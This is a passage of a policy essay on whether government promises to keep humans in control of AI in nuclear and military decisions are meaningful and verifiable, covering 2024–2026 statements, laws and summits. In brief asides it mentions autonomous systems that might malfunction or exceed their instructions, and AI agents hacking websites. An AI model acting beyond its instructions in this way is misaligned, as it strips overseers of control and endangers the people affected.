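A promise of human control may also cover less of a nuclear war than it seems to, because a government could say humans were in control even if they made only the first decision or approved only a general plan. Chris McGuire, who worked on the American policy at the White House, insists that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects AI to make many decisions once a nuclear war has begun, perhaps including further launches. Vaddi imagines a president approving a general plan of attack and autonomous weapons already in the region then finding and striking the targets without further approval.

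The US Congress has also called for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, as AI Frontiers notes. According to Vaddi, Congress encouraged the use of AI to combine data from sensors and intelligence, but referred to "positive human actions" in carrying out nuclear decisions. He thinks this could require both the president and a regional commander to approve a launch. A law is harder to abandon than a sentence in a meeting summary, but this one binds only the United States, and Congress can amend it.

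In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so this one doesn't legally bind any nuclear power, regardless of how that country voted.

### The summits of 2026

Xi called for AI to stay under human control when he visited Washington in September 2026, while President Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI. Neither text limits what a government may delegate to AI.

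In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US-China dialogue on AI to include ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

On 19 November Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the full text published by Xinhua, has four points. The first three concern UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum products and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI, or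 who or what may decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

It also gives no timetable. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The five recognised nuclear-weapon states had already jointly issued the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began threatening countries that might intervene.

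Trump and Xi may have made a more relevant promise in a separate meeting that day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also said that people should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, but he ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". Either promise would go well beyond the 2024 statement, because it would cover conventional war.

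But the Chinese account is different, whereas in 2024 both governments published the same sentence. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, but does not mention an agreement about military decisions. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the United States had not yet published its own account on 20 November. Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ found no details of what these would be (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

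Even if Xi agreed to exactly what Bessent described, a government could delegate a great deal to AI without breaking the promise. A person who can only veto an attack is still "involved" in it. If the promise rules out autonomy only for major actions, it might still allow ships to return fire automatically. The sentence about launching an operation covers only its start, so it might not stop a system from widening an operation that people had started.

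| Text | Status | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper by France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Statement of policy | Informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Conventional and economic decisions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Same sentence in two meeting summaries | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning and advice; everything below nuclear use |
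| Section 1638, for 2025 | US law | American nuclear decisions | Other countries; everything below nuclear use |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Recommendation | Risks of AI in nuclear command and control | Everything below nuclear use |
| US-China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Announcement of talks | Exchange of views; a channel for incidents | Any limit on delegation |
| Declaration by Xi, Putin and Trump, November 2026 | Political statement | Future talks on nuclear risks | AI |
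| Bessent's account of the Trump-Xi talks, November 2026 | Spoken, with no matching Chinese text | Human involvement in military decisions by AI; no autonomy for "major" actions | What counts as involvement or as "major"; economic measures |

None of these texts would stop a government from letting software impose an embargo or cut off a rival's banks. They also do not clearly cover decisions to accept a ceasefire. The American promise of 2022 applies to a decision to stop using nuclear weapons, but a war could continue after such a decision.

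### Why compliance is hard to check

States have checked some promises about weapons thoroughly. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missile but let it keep the SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads with a detector. Trained experts on both sides could confirm the result against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable method for AI. Researchers are trying to work out how models produce their outputs, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

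Satellites don't help much in checking a rival's promise of human control, because two command posts could have the same buildings, aerials and computers even if only one runs software that waits for an officer's approval. Spies or intercepted messages might reveal the difference, but a government could rarely publish such proof without losing the source.

A government can also change software quickly. Suppose inspectors visit a rival's naval headquarters and confirm that its system sends no convoy until a minister signs the order. After they leave, an engineer could remove that step in an afternoon. By contrast, building a missile silo takes many months, which gives other states time to notice and respond.

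Governments also disagree about what counts as human control. In the blockade, one government might say that people were in control because the minister had eight hours to cancel the convoy. Its rival might agree only if the minister had signed an order and seen intelligence from outside the system. Inspectors could observe every step and still disagree about whether the government had kept its promise.

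Some technical checks might help. Inspectors could record a program's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A matching fingerprint a year later would show that this copy had not changed, but the host country could be running a different version elsewhere. The match would also not show whether the officer who approves the system's recommendations reads them.

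Checking hardware may be more practical than checking code. If a missile could be fired only after two officers turned keys in a circuit with no link to a computer network, inspectors could examine the circuit without seeing any code. A state could also store its warheads away from its missiles, so that people would have to move and fit them before any launch. But governments that rely on firing quickly would refuse to separate their warheads, and few would show a rival how their launch circuits work. These checks would also be useless for a decision about sanctions, which needs no special equipment.

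Even a small improvement in checking could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 45% chance that its rival keeps people in control, and the rival then promises to do so. If a rival that had secretly delegated would make the promise just as readily as an honest one, the estimate should stay at 45%. If an honest rival would always make the promise but a secret delegator would do so only 80% of the time, the estimate rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.55 × 0.8), or about 51%. An inspection that an honest rival would always pass, but a secret delegator only 20% of the time, would raise it from 45% to about 80%. In the earlier two-state game, restraint required trust of 17%, 50% or 83%, depending on the payoffs. The promise alone would therefore raise trust just above the 50% threshold, while even the inspection would leave it slightly below 83%.

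States have broken promises that nobody could check. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Treaties with inspections can also expire, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, did in February 2026.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control treaties on AI, partly because the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. For example, two governments might describe to each other how their commanders approve an AI system's recommendations, or invite observers to an exercise. A rival could fake the exercise, but it would still have to decide what human control looks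 like in practice, and the other side could object.

### The proposals of Sisson and Jiang

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai suggested more specific rules. Both researchers belong to an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their proposals, which also cover situations short of nuclear use.

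Sisson wants both countries to agree that only people may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country it attacked might have only minutes to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

Jiang proposes that neither country should let AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because the two governments could otherwise use the same words to justify different amounts of automation.

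Suppose an American system meant only to monitor a Chinese electricity network shuts part of it down by mistake. Chinese officials would see the blackout but couldn't tell whether anyone in Washington had ordered it. If both countries had adopted Sisson's rule, the accident might look worse, because officials who trusted the American promise would conclude that a person had ordered the attack.

Jiang therefore also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an attack was accidental or still under investigation. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche compares the danger to the recent hacking of websites by OpenAI's agents. He writes that if something similar happened between the United States and China, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the attack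 was not deliberate.

A hotline also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused American officials' calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that officials in China avoid speaking to the United States until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. But a government that had ordered an attack could also use the hotline to claim it was an accident. A claim that an attack was accidental would be more convincing if the government immediately shut the system down and shared its records.

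A simpler rule would forbid attacks on power stations, hospitals and banks, whether a person or a machine ordered them. The victim would know that an attack had occurred, although it might struggle to prove who was behind it. Under Sisson's rule, the victim would also have to find out whether a person or a machine in the attacker's headquarters had ordered it. But governments are less likely to accept the simpler rule, because they may want to keep the option of such attacks in a war.

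Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China handles AI through the Foreign Ministry department that also deals with nuclear weapons, while the United States divides it among several agencies. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

### What is known about China and Russia

Without inspections, governments have to rely on indirect evidence. For example, a study cited by AI Frontiers covered over 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is reassuring only to the extent that a secret programme would have appeared in public requests. Suppose a government initially puts the chance of such a programme at 10%. If the programme would have left a trace in the requests 90% of the time, finding none lowers the estimate to about 1%. If it would have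 left a trace only 20% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 8%. The second case seems closer to the truth, because armed forces rarely advertise work on nuclear command systems.

The Chinese military is much more open about its plans for conventional war. AI Frontiers reports that the military wants AI to help commanders attack quickly, coordinate drone swarms, and link forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space. In June, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that weapons should remain under human control. In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. These positions are compatible if human control means that Beijing decides whether to go to war and machines do much of the fighting.

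Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute regards the 2024 statement as an important point of agreement between China and the United States. But she sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. This wouldn't break their promise, since the statement does not cover warning or analysis. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI in the United States were a lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work.

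Less is known about Russia, which has not publicly matched the American and Chinese statement. Bessent described an understanding between Trump and Xi only. Russia still operates Perimeter, although the Soviet version apparently kept people in the chain of command. McGuire thinks Russia has more reason to automate than the United States because Russian leaders are less confident that their officers would carry out a launch order.

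The Shenzhen declaration could still help, because it commits Russia to talks on nuclear risks. The United States and China could use those talks to ask Putin to accept the sentence on human control that Xi accepted in 2024. If he refused, they would learn something about Russia's plans, though he might refuse only to get a concession.

### Whether the promises cost anything

AI Frontiers suggests that the promises have little effect because neither Biden nor Xi wanted to delegate decisions to AI anyway. McGuire's recollections support this view. When he proposed in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions, Defense Department officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. He thinks the sentence ruling it out got into the 2022 review partly because officials had more important matters to argue about. Bessent similarly said that the understanding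 of November 2026 would not affect the two countries' competition over AI.

Others think the promises will matter later, when delegation becomes more tempting. An officer who opposes an automated launch system can point to a public commitment. A president who wanted such a system might have to ask Congress to change the law, which would alert the opposition and foreign governments. McGuire notes that the American promise also gave diplomats a commitment they could ask China to match.

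China's long resistance to making the promise may not mean that it had to give anything up. China has generally avoided commitments on nuclear weapons, and it still rejects three-way talks on reducing them. It may have resisted to avoid setting a precedent for such talks, even if it had no interest in automated launch. The reason for the missing clause in the State Department's declaration is also unclear. Some government may have objected to it, or the drafters may have thought it irrelevant to the many signatories without nuclear weapons.

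If promises of human control require leaders to give up nothing they want, they are also easier to trust for now. Soviet leaders broke the biological weapons ban because they wanted the weapons. A leader who wants to make the launch decision personally has no such reason to break a promise of human control. But the leader's interests could change, for example if a rival learned to track the country's missile submarines. The leader would then be most tempted to break the promise, and nobody could check whether it had been kept.

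Promises of human control are probably less reliable for conventional war. Armed forces gain a lot from automating their defences, and they would immediately lose some of that benefit if they seriously limited what machines may do there. This may be why Bessent ruled out autonomy only for "major" actions, although he wanted people involved in every military decision that AI makes. McGuire expects armed forces to need fully autonomous weapons eventually, and says that Defense Department officials are uncomfortable with setting firm limits beyond the nuclear decision.

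The absence of automated launch systems cannot settle the disagreement, because both views predict it. Better evidence would come from a state that had a strong reason to delegate. Suppose a nuclear power discovered that its missiles were vulnerable, and its generals proposed an automatic response. If the records showed that officials rejected or redesigned the system because the state had promised to keep humans in control, the promise would have made a difference. If they rejected it because the president wanted to keep the decision, the promise would have been unnecessary. If they adopted it and described it as under human control, the promise would have failed without anyone openly breaking it.

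Governments could also show now how much they are willing to give up to keep humans in control. China and the United States could publish the same text of what Trump and Xi agreed in November, defining a major operation and what the person involved must do. They could also spend money on human control, such as on communications that would let leaders give orders after an attack. Accepting limits on automated return fire at sea would be stronger evidence, because a navy that kept to them might lose ships.
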